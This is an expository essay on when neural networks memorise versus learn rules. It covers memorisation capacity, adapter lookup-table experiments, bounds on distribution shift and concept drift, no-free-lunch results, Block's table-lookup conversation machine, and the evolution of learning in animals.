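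Network size also matters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a race between the time a network needs to memorise its data and the time it needs to generalise. It estimates that the small Transformers it tested can store about 0.785 bits per parameter, plus a constant 625 bits. If the same figures held for addition modulo 113, a network with fewer than about 32,500 parameters could not get all 3,830 training sums right by storage alone.

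Modular addition is unusual in having one exact rule and no exceptions, but something similar may happen with messier data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), cites work by Arpit and colleagues in which networks tended to memorise noisy or mislabelled examples when the dataset was small and generalised better when it was large. This is consistent with a critical dataset size, but more data also helps a learner in other ways.

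### How much a network can store

A language model may have more training data than it has room to store as a table. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured that room in bits. A model that predicts a text well can be used to compress it, because likely words get short codes. If a trained model compresses a text to a shorter length than a reference model that represents the general regularities of the data, the difference counts as memorisation. The reference model is needed because a model can predict some text without having stored it. For example, a model that can do arithmetic can work out 2^100, even if the answer appeared in its training data.

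Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training models on random sequences, which can only be memorised. As they added data, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision was not used for storage.

Other estimates are lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li, who found about 2 bits per parameter when a model saw each fact 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it saw each 100 times. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained on top of a finished model.

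| Estimate | What the model stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Made-up facts, 1,000 exposures each | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Made-up facts, 100 exposures each | 1 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random sequences, in an adapter | 2.0 or more |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.785 |

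The estimates come from networks that differ in data, architecture and length of training, so they do not contradict one another. None of them supports a single constant for all networks, but they all fall within a factor of five of each other.

Even the highest figure is small compared with the amount of text used to train language models. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 28.8 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. Such a model can store some passages word for word, but not most of its training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

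A table of sums outgrows any network even faster. The table for two numbers of up to three digits has a million entries of about 11 bits each, which would fit into about 3 million parameters at the storage rate Morris and colleagues found. With up to six digits, the table has a trillion entries of about 21 bits each and would need 5.8 trillion parameters. A model with a few billion parameters that reliably adds any two six-digit numbers must therefore be computing most of the answers.

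When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised particular passages until their capacity was full. With more data, this memorisation decreased and the models began to learn general patterns. Test error also showed double descent, meaning that it fell, rose and then fell again as the dataset grew. This happened around the point where the dataset began to exceed the model's capacity.

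Morris and colleagues call this shift grokking too, but it differs from what happens in modular addition, where the dataset stays the same and the network can memorise all of it, as its perfect recall early in training shows. Running out of capacity can push a model towards general patterns, but a network may also learn a rule when it has capacity to spare.

A shortage of capacity does not make a network learn a rule when the data contain none. With random sequences, the number of stored bits levels off. In one case from the adapter experiments, the largest dataset left no measurable trace of any single sequence within the training budget. Even so, one model's adapter reduced the average code length for random sequences it had never seen from 1,068 to about 840 bits, against a minimum of 704, because it had learned the overall frequency of the random tokens, the only regularity in the data.

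### A table that no rule can complete

A model's success on unseen cases is evidence that it learned a rule only if memorised answers could not have produced that success. The reverse check is a task in which no rule can help. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) builds one from a table that assigns an unrelated word to each letter of the alphabet, so knowing the words for A and B gives no clue to the word for C. The model has to reply with the word assigned to the first letter of its input.

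They trained two types of adapter on models from four families, using eight examples that covered eight of the 26 letters. The shift adapter adds the same numbers to the model's internal state for every input. LoRA makes a small change to the model's weight matrices, so its effect can vary with the input. All test inputs were new, but some began with a letter from the training examples.

| Adapter | Correct, letters seen in training | Correct, unseen letters |
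|---|---|---|
| Shift adapter | 28% | 0.1% |
| LoRA | 48% | 0% |

Recall was uneven even for letters in the training examples, and the shift adapter's ranged from 6 per cent in one model family to 49 per cent in another. But the adapters were almost never right about an unseen letter, as we would expect if they had only stored the examples.

For comparison, Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on tasks with a rule, such as repeating the input or returning its last word. With eight examples, the adapters achieved 68 per cent of the improvement they got from 80 examples, again on inputs they had not seen. Averaging adapters trained on different examples also affected the two kinds of task differently. When the task was to answer in a particular style, such as in French or as a pirate, averaging three adapters raised the share of the full improvement from 47 to 59 per cent. On the table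 of letters, averaging lowered it from 10 to 7 per cent, because each adapter held different entries.

Filling a shift adapter beyond its capacity makes it less accurate and does not make it store entries more efficiently. It answered 99 entries correctly from a table of 100 and 216 from a table of 300, but only 115 from a table of 500. It had no rule to use instead, so the extra entries interfered with the others.

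The experiment separates storage from a rule, but it does not show a network discovering a rule. The models could already repeat a text before anyone trained an adapter, and the eight examples only had to switch that ability on. In a further test, the adapters had to count the vowels in a list of invented words and give the remainder after division by three. Although this task follows an exact rule and they had 10,000 training examples, the shift adapters got only 36 to 40 per cent of new lists right, hardly more than the 33 per cent expected from guessing and close to their score on random labels. A larger LoRA reached 52 and 55 per cent on the two models for which Gröger and colleagues report it. Failure on unseen cases therefore does not prove that a task has no rule, because the learner may be unable to represent it.

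### Compression as an explanation

Chollet had grokking in mind when he spoke to Patel of memorisation plus regularisation. He said that a network starts with a point-by-point list of answers, and training keeps "pruning" the list until it is simple enough to generalise. He called this an instance of the minimum description length principle, the idea that the shortest program that reproduces the data generalises best.

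The principle explains a good deal. It asks for the smallest total of two lengths:

$$L(\text{rule}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{rule})$$

The second term covers whatever the rule leaves unexplained. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels are wrong. A complete list of labels takes 166,000 bits. Given a rule that gets all the others right, recording which labels are exceptions and what they are takes about 39,000 bits. If the rule is shorter than about 127,000 bits, storing it with the exceptions takes fewer bits than the complete list. That matches the networks that learned the regularity and the random labels together. The principle also makes sense of ungrokking, since a rule can be longer than the list it would replace when there are few cases to cover.

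Pruning is a less accurate description of what happens inside the network. Nanda and colleagues found that a separate circuit formed alongside the stored answers and replaced them, rather than the stored answers gradually shrinking into a formula. Compression may explain why the rule replaced the stored answers, but not how the network built the rule.

Explicit regularisation, meaning a penalty or restriction, does not fully explain why networks learn a rule either. Zhang and colleagues trained a network without weight decay or altered copies of the pictures, and it classified 85.75 per cent of new pictures correctly. Adding weight decay raised that only to 86.03 per cent, and most of the networks they tried could fit random labels even with weight decay. They concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. Chollet could reply that the training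 method itself favours simple solutions, and Zhang and colleagues show that for linear models it finds solutions with small weights. But they add that this does not explain why some networks generalise better than others.

Calling the result memorisation also hides a measurable difference between a list of sums and the circuit for modular addition. Both are stored in the weights, but the list takes more space with every entry and provides no answer for sums left out of it. The circuit generalises because it computes every sum while staying the same size.

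Chollet's narrower claim still holds, because the generalisation in grokking is local on his scale. The network saw nearly a third of all possible sums, and the rest came from the same table. It learned a rule for one modulus, and the experiment did not require that rule to work for another. Learning it also took many passes over thousands of examples. Grokking shows that a network can learn a general procedure from training on a fixed task, but not that it could work out a new one from a few examples when the task changes.

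## What each kind of change does to stored answers

A table that lists every sum modulo 113 and a network that computes the sums give the same answers as long as the questions stay the same. Suppose the task changes after training ends, and nobody updates the table. The change may make some cases more common and others rarer, introduce inputs that could not have occurred in training, or alter the correct answers.

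### When the frequencies shift

Under a stationary distribution, the expected error of a table built from *n* examples is the missing mass. A shift in frequencies can't alter what the table holds. The chance that training missed case *i* is still (1 − *p_i*)^*n*, where *p_i* is the old probability of the case, but the case now comes up with a new probability *q_i*:

$$E'_n = \sum_i q_i (1 - p_i)^n$$

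A task might have 2,000 cases in two groups of 1,000, with equal frequencies within each group. Group A receives 99 per cent of the 10,000 training examples and group B receives 1 per cent. The table then holds practically all of group A but only about 95 cases from group B. While group B is rare, the error is only about 0.9 per cent, because the 905 missing cases seldom come up. If the two groups swap frequencies, the error rises to about 90 per cent, even though the correct answer to every case stays the same.

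This can't be predicted from the training data. About 91 of the 10,000 examples occur only once, so the usual estimate of the missing mass is 0.9 per cent. That estimate is right for the old frequencies, but later changes in the frequencies don't affect it.

If no case becomes more than *c* times as common as it was in training, no term in the sum grows by more than a factor of *c*, and neither does the error. In the example, *c* is 99 and the error grows by a factor of about 98, so the swap causes close to the largest increase possible for a shift of its size. A shift in which no case more than doubles in frequency can at most double the error. Some shifts reduce the error, which would fall to 0.005 per cent if group B disappeared.

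### New inputs and changed answers

An input outside the support of the training distribution has *p_i* = 0, so training misses it with probability 1, however large *n* is. It therefore adds its full frequency under the new distribution to the error. If a tenth of the inputs are of this kind and the rest follow the old frequencies, the error in the example is 10.8 per cent.

A table that copies the nearest stored answer always returns an answer for such an input. However, Cover and Hart's guarantee no longer holds, because it assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the stored ones. If the table holds only photographs, the nearest neighbour of a cartoon cat may remain a poor match no matter how many photographs are added.

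When the correct answers change, some of the table's entries become stale, meaning they were right when stored but are now wrong. Suppose that a tenth of the answers change, weighted by how often they come up, and that the change affects stored and missing cases equally. The error is again 10.8 per cent, but its make-up is different.

| Change after training | Error | Inputs with no entry | Inputs with a stale entry |
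|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Groups A and B swap frequencies | 89.6% | 89.6% | 0% |
| A tenth of inputs are new | 10.8% | 10.8% | 0% |
| A tenth of answers change | 10.8% | 0.9% | 9.9% |

A program can detect that an input has no entry and pass the question to a person, but it can't detect a stale entry without comparing it with the new answers. More data from the old distribution fills gaps in the table but doesn't correct stale entries, and some of the answers it adds will also be out of date.

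Rules go out of date as well. Suppose that the modulus in modular addition changes from 113 to 112. For numbers from 0 to 111, this changes the answer whenever the ordinary sum is 112 or more, which is just under half of the cases. The circuit that computes sums modulo 113 now gets exactly these cases wrong, and so does the table. A rule does better than a table on cases that training missed, but it has no advantage on cases that training covered and whose answers have since changed, unless someone corrects it.

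### A bound on the damage

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much a shift can hurt a classifier of any kind. They call the distribution that supplies the labelled training examples the source, and the one on which the classifier has to work the target. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the mail of current users and then applied to the mail of a new one. Let *h* be a classifier with two possible answers, drawn from some class *H* of classifiers that the learner considers. With probability at least 1 − δ, every *h* in the class satisfies

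$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat d_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

The left side is the error on the target, which is what we want to know. The first term on the right is the error on the source.

The second term measures how differently the two distributions spread their inputs, but only over regions where two classifiers in *H* disagree. It is large if one such region is much more common in one distribution than in the other. One can estimate it without target labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best classifier of the right kind mistakes 30 per cent of the old messages for new ones and 30 per cent of the new for old, the term is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it can do no better than guess, the term is zero.

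The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating that difference from samples of *m'* unlabelled inputs from each distribution. It depends on *d*, the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With *d* = 10 and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.57 for 10,000 inputs and 0.07 for a million. A class of networks that could fit every labelling of 50,000 photographs would have a *d* of at least 50,000. The term would then be at least 4.8 even with a million inputs, which is too large to be a useful limit on an error that can't exceed 1.

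The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error on source and target that any single classifier in the class can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both, and training on the source alone is unlikely to find one that does well on the target.

Different shifts affect different terms of the bound. In the two-group example, suppose the class contains every possible table and a missing answer counts as wrong. A complete table is right before and after the swap, so λ is zero, but half the divergence is 0.98. Without the sampling term, the bound is 0.009 + 0.98, or 98.9 per cent, and the actual error is 89.6 per cent. If the inputs stay the same and every label flips, the divergence is zero but λ is 1, because any classifier that is right about an input before the flip is wrong about it afterwards.

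The spam filters that Jáñez-Martino and colleagues tested on later mail could have failed because unfamiliar messages increased the divergence or because a change in what people regard as spam increased λ. Estimating the divergence requires only unlabelled mail, but estimating λ requires labels for some of the new mail.

The error can be small even when the bound is large. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) calls the bound loose because it ignores anything the learner might do to adapt. Many later methods try to shrink the bound by training a network to represent its inputs so that source and target look alike, while keeping the source error low. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) points out that this minimises only the first two terms. The target error still depends on λ, and the paper proves a lower bound on λ that applies to any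 method of this type.

### When no answer has changed and learning still fails

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that covariate shift can harm even a very good learner, although the correct answer to every input stays the same.

In one of their examples, numbered points are evenly spaced along a line, and the answer is 0 for odd points and 1 for even points. Training uses only the odd points, and only even points appear afterwards. Each point has a single answer that never changes, so this is a covariate shift. If the points lie close together, every interval contains almost the same share of the odd points as of the even ones, and the divergence is close to zero. A table that copies the nearest stored answer is still wrong every time, because all its stored answers are 0.

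A better algorithm would not help. Suppose the learner sees the odd points with their answers and the even points without them. These data are equally consistent with every even point having the answer 0 and with every even point having the answer 1. Whatever the learner predicts for the even points, its error rates on them in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one case it will be wrong at least half the time.

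Two theorems show that covariate shift with a small divergence does not guarantee success, and neither does covariate shift with a small λ. In each case, there are distributions for which any learner without labelled target examples can face a labelling that, with probability at least one half, it gets wrong at least half the time. A small divergence and a small λ are sufficient together, and with both, knowing that the answers haven't changed doesn't help the learner in the worst case.

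A popular remedy for covariate shift is to re-weight the training examples so that those resembling the new inputs count for more. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show that re-weighting can make a learner much better or much worse. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner uses a single threshold, answering 1 below it and 0 above it. The training inputs are spread evenly over the range, and the correct answer is 1 except between 0.85 and 0.95, where it is 0. The best threshold is 0.85, which gives wrong answers only in the top 5 per cent of the range.

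If all new inputs fall in that top 5 per cent, the threshold misclassifies every one of them. Re-weighting gives more weight to the training examples from the top of the range, which moves the threshold up to 1 and removes the errors. But if the answers at the top have since changed to 0, the original threshold classifies every new input correctly, and re-weighting drives the error towards 100 per cent. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

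The first version also shows that a table can do better than a rule. With enough training examples, nearest-neighbour recall would have stored the right answers for the top of the range and kept giving them. The threshold is more compact, but it fits only 95 per cent of the old inputs. A correct rule stays correct under any covariate shift, but an approximate rule can fail completely if the new inputs all fall where it was wrong.

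In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner reach a similar result about the amount of data a learner needs. Even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the number of examples can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also identify settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled inputs from the target, which are often much easier to get than labelled ones.

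### No free lunch

If the future can relate to the past in any way, no learner has an advantage over another. The no-free-lunch theorems make this precise. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings, which gives 2^3 = 8 possible histories. A prediction method has to make a guess in seven situations: before the first morning, after each of the two possible first mornings, and after each of the four possible pairs of mornings. There are therefore 2^7 = 128 possible methods.

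All 128 methods have the same record: each predicts all three mornings correctly in one of the eight histories, two mornings in three histories, one morning in another three, and none in the last. After any past, equally many histories continue each way, so any guess is right in half of them. The 128 include a method that always predicts a tasty breakfast, one that predicts today will be like yesterday, and one that predicts the opposite. If all histories are equally likely, each method is wrong half the time on average, and the methods that use past breakfasts do no better than the one that ignores them.

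David Wolpert proved the general result for learning from labelled examples in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). For any two learning algorithms, the first has the lower expected error in as many situations as the second does. The result holds when error is measured by counting wrong answers, but Wolpert notes that it fails for some other measures, such as squared error. It also applies to cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the algorithm that does best on data held back from training, which is beaten by choosing the algorithm that does worst on that data as often as it wins.

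The theorem counts only cases that were absent from training. Stored answers to training cases remain useful if the correct answers stay the same. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a textbook version that includes training cases and in which the learner sees at most half of all possible inputs. For any such learner, some task produces an expected error above one quarter, although another learner would make no errors on it. A table that stores the answers to half of the equally likely cases and guesses the rest would have roughly that expected error.

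Researchers dispute how far the theorem applies to real tasks, because it weights all possible tasks equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a reply by Rao and colleagues that this amounts to assuming a random universe, in which past examples carry no information about new ones and all algorithms are, unsurprisingly, equally bad. Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers one algorithm has to show that the real distribution of tasks favours it. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) treats the uniform weighting as a tool for proving results about other distributions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is on Wolpert, because he gives no good reason to assume a uniform distribution, or any objective distribution, over possible tasks.

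A weaker claim holds without weighting the possible situations. For every method that relies only on the data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well. This is enough to refute the idea that intelligence could cope with every kind of change, because whatever procedure a system uses to adapt, some change to the task will make it fail.

Learning under change works only if something stays the same and the learner exploits it. Suppose the right answer each day is yes or no, and it switches overnight with probability 0.1. Repeating yesterday's answer is then right 90 per cent of the time, whereas any single stored answer is right about half the time in the long run. If the answer switches with probability 0.9, the best method is to give the opposite of yesterday's answer. If it switches with probability 0.5, no method beats guessing. In the first two cases,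 the learner can exploit the constant rate of switching, but only if it has some reason to expect that rate to stay constant.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe many standard algorithms as taking two inputs, the data and a model that expresses what the user assumes about the task. These algorithms provably do about as well as the model allows, but this guarantee is useful only to the extent that the model suits the task.

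### A table for a changing task

Repeating yesterday's answer is a fixed procedure, which can be written as a table with two entries, "yes yesterday, yes today" and "no yesterday, no today". The table stays the same, but its answers follow changes in the task because its key is what happened yesterday.

The same method works for any task with a finite number of steps and finitely many possible observations. The table's key is the whole history up to the present. Given that history, the probabilities of what comes next are fixed, however much the task changes along the way. Some action is therefore best after each history, and the table can list it. Strictly speaking, then, storing answers can solve such a task even when it changes.

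The table would usually be far too big to store. With 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 complete histories. Storing one bit for each would take 12.5 exabytes, about 680,000 times the size of the seven-piece chess tablebase. A computer collecting the entries from experience would need about 3,200 years, even if it recorded a billion different histories a second.

A short rule can sometimes replace the whole table. In a game with 20 symbols, each round begins by giving every symbol one of two labels at random. The player sees the full list of labels and is then asked for the label of one symbol. The player can always answer correctly by finding the symbol in the list and reading its label. A table that stores one label for each symbol is right only half the time, because the labels change every round. A table keyed to the entire list is always right, but there are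 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible labellings, and with 20 possible questions about each it needs about 21 million entries. After 21 million rounds, a learner filling this table from experience would still have no entry for 37 per cent of new rounds.

The rule is to find the symbol in the list and copy the label next to it. This rule works for every labelling, and it would stay the same even if the list grew to 300 symbols, which could be labelled in about 2 × 10^90 ways.

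Whether this game has a stationary distribution depends on what counts as an input. The distribution is stationary if the input is the whole list together with the question, because lists and questions always come from the same distribution, but not if the input is a symbol, because the right answer for a symbol keeps changing. Under the first definition, a new list is an unseen case rather than a change in the task. In such tasks, Chollet's contrast between a static world and a changing one becomes a contrast between a distribution with few possible inputs and one with a vast number.

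Stored answers can handle predictable change. A tide table can list the height of the sea for every day of the coming year because the heights follow a known pattern. A spam filter could likewise store separate answers for the Christmas season. Stored answers are less reliable when changes depend on too many possible histories to list, or when no earlier history resembles them. A rule can also fail in the second case.

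### Block's conversation machine

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a table over histories for a different purpose. His paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. It argues against a definition that says a system has conversational intelligence if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone might say to it. The definition builds on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour, and tries to tell which is which.

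McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, describes Block's machine, which stores a list of all possible hour-long conversations in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start with it, picks one and types its next line. After the judge's second sentence, it looks for conversations that start with all three lines so far, and so on until the hour ends. In a second version, the programmers store only one reply to each thing the judge could say at each point. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence on display belongs to its programmers.

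The machine could appear to learn. If the judge made up a word in the fifth minute and used it again in the fortieth, the table would hold a suitable reply, because its key includes everything the judge has typed. McDermott notes that the table would also have to store delays, since a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. He adds that the method works only if there is a fixed time limit and the judges don't compare their conversations, because the same table governs all of them.

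No one could build such a table. If a message can have 500 characters, and the judge uses only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^716 possible opening messages of full length. Most of them are gibberish, but the table must include sensible replies to those too. Copeland and Proudfoot, whose reply McDermott discusses, therefore don't count the table as a counterexample to Turing's claim. They read him as claiming only that a machine that passes the test in the actual world thinks, and no such table can exist there. Dowe and Hajek, whom McDermott also cites, would require the program to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress its information about the world.

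Other replies argue that even if the machine could exist, it wouldn't prove Block's point. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. McDermott questions whether it lacks intelligence at all. If cognitive science one day produced a program that models a human mind, automatic rules could transform it, step by step, into a table that gives the same replies, without anyone having to think up the replies or act them out. He argues that if the original program was intelligent, we can't rule out that the table is too.

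McDermott reports that most people who hear Block's argument accept it, and his own reply works only if a computational model of the mind is possible. He and Block both accept that a fixed table could carry on an hour's conversation, but they differ over where its entries come from. For the question of storage, that difference matters more than whether such a machine would be intelligent. Block's programmers supply the replies themselves. McDermott's table, like the one for Connect Four, is computed and needs no recorded conversations, but someone must first have a program that can already hold the conversation without the table.

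## How the speed of change decides between storing, updating and learning

Suppose a program answers each question from a table, then receives the correct answer and updates the entry. How well this works depends on how often an item's answer changes and how often the item comes up.

Let γ be the rate per step at which an item's answer changes to a new random one, and *p* the rate at which the item comes up. Its entry is stale for some fraction *s* of the time. An up-to-date entry goes stale at rate γ, so on average this happens (1 − *s*)γ times per step. The program corrects a stale entry the next time the item comes up, which happens *sp* times per step. The entry alternates between the two states, so in the long run the two numbers are equal:

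$$(1-s)\gamma = sp \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + p}$$

If the answer changes every 1,000 steps on average, an item that comes up every 100 steps has a stale entry 9 per cent of the time, and one that comes up every 10,000 steps has a stale entry 91 per cent of the time. To keep staleness to 5 per cent, an item has to come up 19 times for every change in its answer. Updating therefore works well for common items but does little for rare ones. Some stale entries are still right by luck, because the new random answer can match the old one. With two equally likely answers, an entry that is stale 91 per cent of the time is wrong 45 per cent of the time, which is only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random.

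For the table as a whole, each item counts in proportion to how often it comes up, so the share of questions without an up-to-date entry is

$$\sum_i p_i \, \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + p_i}$$

An entry is up to date only if its item has come up since the answer last changed, and anything the program saw before then is of no use for that item. A table in a changing world is therefore like a table in a fixed world that started collecting examples about 1/γ steps ago, and it never gets past that point however long it runs. Here is the result for the two distributions used earlier, 1,000 equally likely cases and a Zipf distribution with α = 1:

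| Average steps between changes | Stale or missing, 1,000 equally likely cases | Stale or missing, Zipf with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

All this assumes that answers change independently, so the program can't learn anything about one answer by seeing another. But many answers often change for the same reason. When the modulus in the addition task changes from 113 to 112, 6,216 sums in the table become wrong at once, and the program has to see each new answer before it can correct the old one. A learner that already has the rule for modular addition can work out the new modulus from a single example. If 100 + 50 is now 38, the modulus must be 112.

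### Following a moving target

In *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, Helmbold and Long (1994) ask how fast a task can change before a learner loses track of it. They illustrate the problem with Rip van Winkle, who slept for 20 years and woke to a world he no longer understood. In their version, he wakes at intervals. Each time, he answers a random question, hears the correct answer and goes back to sleep while the world changes a little.

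The drift rate Δ measures how much it changes. It is the largest probability, over all pairs of successive steps, that the old and new targets give different answers to a random input:

$$\Pr[h_t(x) \ne h_{t+1}(x)] \le \Delta$$

Here *h_t* is the correct classifier at step *t*. The distribution of inputs stays the same, so drift in this sense is gradual concept shift. The drift must be limited, because no learner can beat guessing if a coin toss at every step decides all the answers.

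Helmbold and Long's algorithm uses only the most recent *m* examples. It searches a class of classifiers for the one that disagrees with the fewest of these examples, then uses that classifier for the next prediction. The hard part is choosing *m*, the length of the memory window.

Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, give a bound that shows the trade-off. An example that is *i* steps old has an outdated answer with probability at most *i*Δ, so in a window of *m* examples about *m*Δ/2 of the answers are outdated on average. A short window has few outdated answers but also few examples from which to identify the right classifier, which costs an error of about *d*/*m*, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is roughly

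$$\frac{m\Delta}{2} + \frac{d}{m}$$

The first term grows with *m* and the second shrinks. The sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{\Delta}}, \qquad \text{error} \approx \sqrt{2d\Delta}$$

For a class with *d* = 10, the formulas give these values:

| Drift rate Δ | Best window | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4,472 examples | 0.45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 447 examples | 4.5% |
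| 1 in 100 | 45 examples | 45% |

The constants are omitted, so only the proportions are meaningful. If drift is a hundred times faster, the best window is a tenth as long and the error is ten times larger. Rip van Winkle has to wake four times as often to halve his error. If he wakes weekly instead of daily, the bound on his error rises by a factor of about 2.6, the square root of seven.

A cleverer algorithm could not do much better in general. Helmbold and Long prove that for two standard classes, half-spaces (a flat boundary with one answer on each side) and boxes, no algorithm can guarantee an error of ε once the drift rate exceeds a constant times ε²/*d*, even with unlimited computing power. Their algorithm tolerates drift within a logarithmic factor of that limit.

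The clock-face example is a special case of the dependence on *d*. A table with 1,000 freely chosen entries can label its cases in every possible way, so it has a VC dimension of 1,000. If the learner knows that the right classifier belongs to a class with a VC dimension of 10, the error bound is ten times lower at the same drift rate. The bound describes the worst case, and a table whose answers change at random, one at a time, can do better. But the smaller class still has an advantage, because every new example affects all of its predictions rather than a single entry.

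In practice the learner does not know the drift rate, so the algorithm that Hanneke and colleagues propose chooses the window from the data. It looks for the longest window in which some classifier in the class makes few mistakes, both over the whole window and over every shorter stretch ending at the present. If one classifier still fits the last 1,000 examples, the oldest of them cannot be badly out of date. After a sudden change, no classifier fits the examples on both sides of it, and the window shrinks. The resulting error bound is close to what a learner could achieve by knowing the drift rates in advance, and it holds however irregular those rates are.

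Hanneke and colleagues also study points on a circle, with classifiers that divide it in half with a line through the centre. They show that some learner can bring its long-run share of mistakes down to zero if, and only if, the average drift rate also falls to zero. In the proof, a coin toss at each step decides how the dividing line turns. Past examples contain no information about the next toss, so the learner keeps making mistakes in proportion to the drift, and if the drift is steady, some error remains however much experience the learner has.

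A rule also helps a learner decide which answers to check. For half-spaces with evenly spread inputs, Hanneke and colleagues give an algorithm that asks for the correct answer only when an input lies near its current boundary, since a small movement of the boundary can affect only those inputs. It needs answers for about a √(*d*Δ) fraction of the inputs, apart from logarithmic factors. A table doesn't narrow down which answers to check, because any of its entries may be out of date.

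### When evolution favours learning

Chollet's argument about evolution concerns two stores of information: genes, which change over generations, and an animal's memory, which changes within its lifetime. He took people's ability to learn as a sign that their world changes.

The biologist David Stephens proposed a more exact condition in 1991. According to the summary in *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994), learning is an advantage when conditions change between generations but are regular within one. A calculation shows why both parts of the condition matter. Suppose an animal eats 20 meals in its life and each time chooses between two foods, only one of which is good. A learner guesses at the first meal, finds out which food is good and sticks to it.

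If the same food has been good for thousands of generations, an animal with an inherited preference gets all 20 meals right and the learner averages 19.5. If the good food changes at random between generations but stays the same within a lifetime, the inherited preference averages 10 and the learner still averages 19.5. If the good food changes at random before every meal, both average 10. Learning also has drawbacks, such as the energy needed to maintain a memory, so fixed behaviour is better when change is very slow or very fast, as in the first and third cases.

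When change is fast, learning can do worse than a fixed choice even if learning takes no time or effort. Suppose one food is good at 80 per cent of meals and another at the remaining 20 per cent, independently of what happened before. Always choosing the first food is right 80 per cent of the time. Choosing whatever was good last time is right only when the same food is good twice in a row, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time.

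Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, use a model of this kind, the flag model, to study foraging bumblebees. The model separates certainty, which is how often a single action is the best one, from reliability, which is how well experience indicates what is best now. In the example, certainty is 80 per cent and reliability is 68 per cent, so the animal should ignore its experience. Change lowers certainty, which favours learning, but fast enough change also lowers reliability.

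Aimee Dunlap and Stephens tested the hypothesis that the reliability of associations in a population's past shapes what its members can learn. They let fruit flies evolve in environments with different statistics, rather than picking out the best learners to breed. Flies met an unpleasant-tasting chemical paired with a colour or an odour, and Dunlap and Stephens varied how reliable each pairing was. The experiment ran for dozens of generations, according to *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on animals that can fend for themselves soon after birth. The results supported the hypothesis.

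Rats show a similar pattern, though no experimenter bred them for it. They readily associate an upset stomach with something they tasted earlier, but not with a light or a sound, as *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* recounts. Biologists call this prepared learning. Taste is a far more likely clue to bad food than light is, and this was already true before rats evolved. Rats inherit a fixed assumption about where to look for the cause, and they learn from experience which particular food it was. The same paper describes differences in how fast animals learn and how long they remember as adjustments of one mechanism to different ecological conditions, which is the biological counterpart of choosing a memory window.

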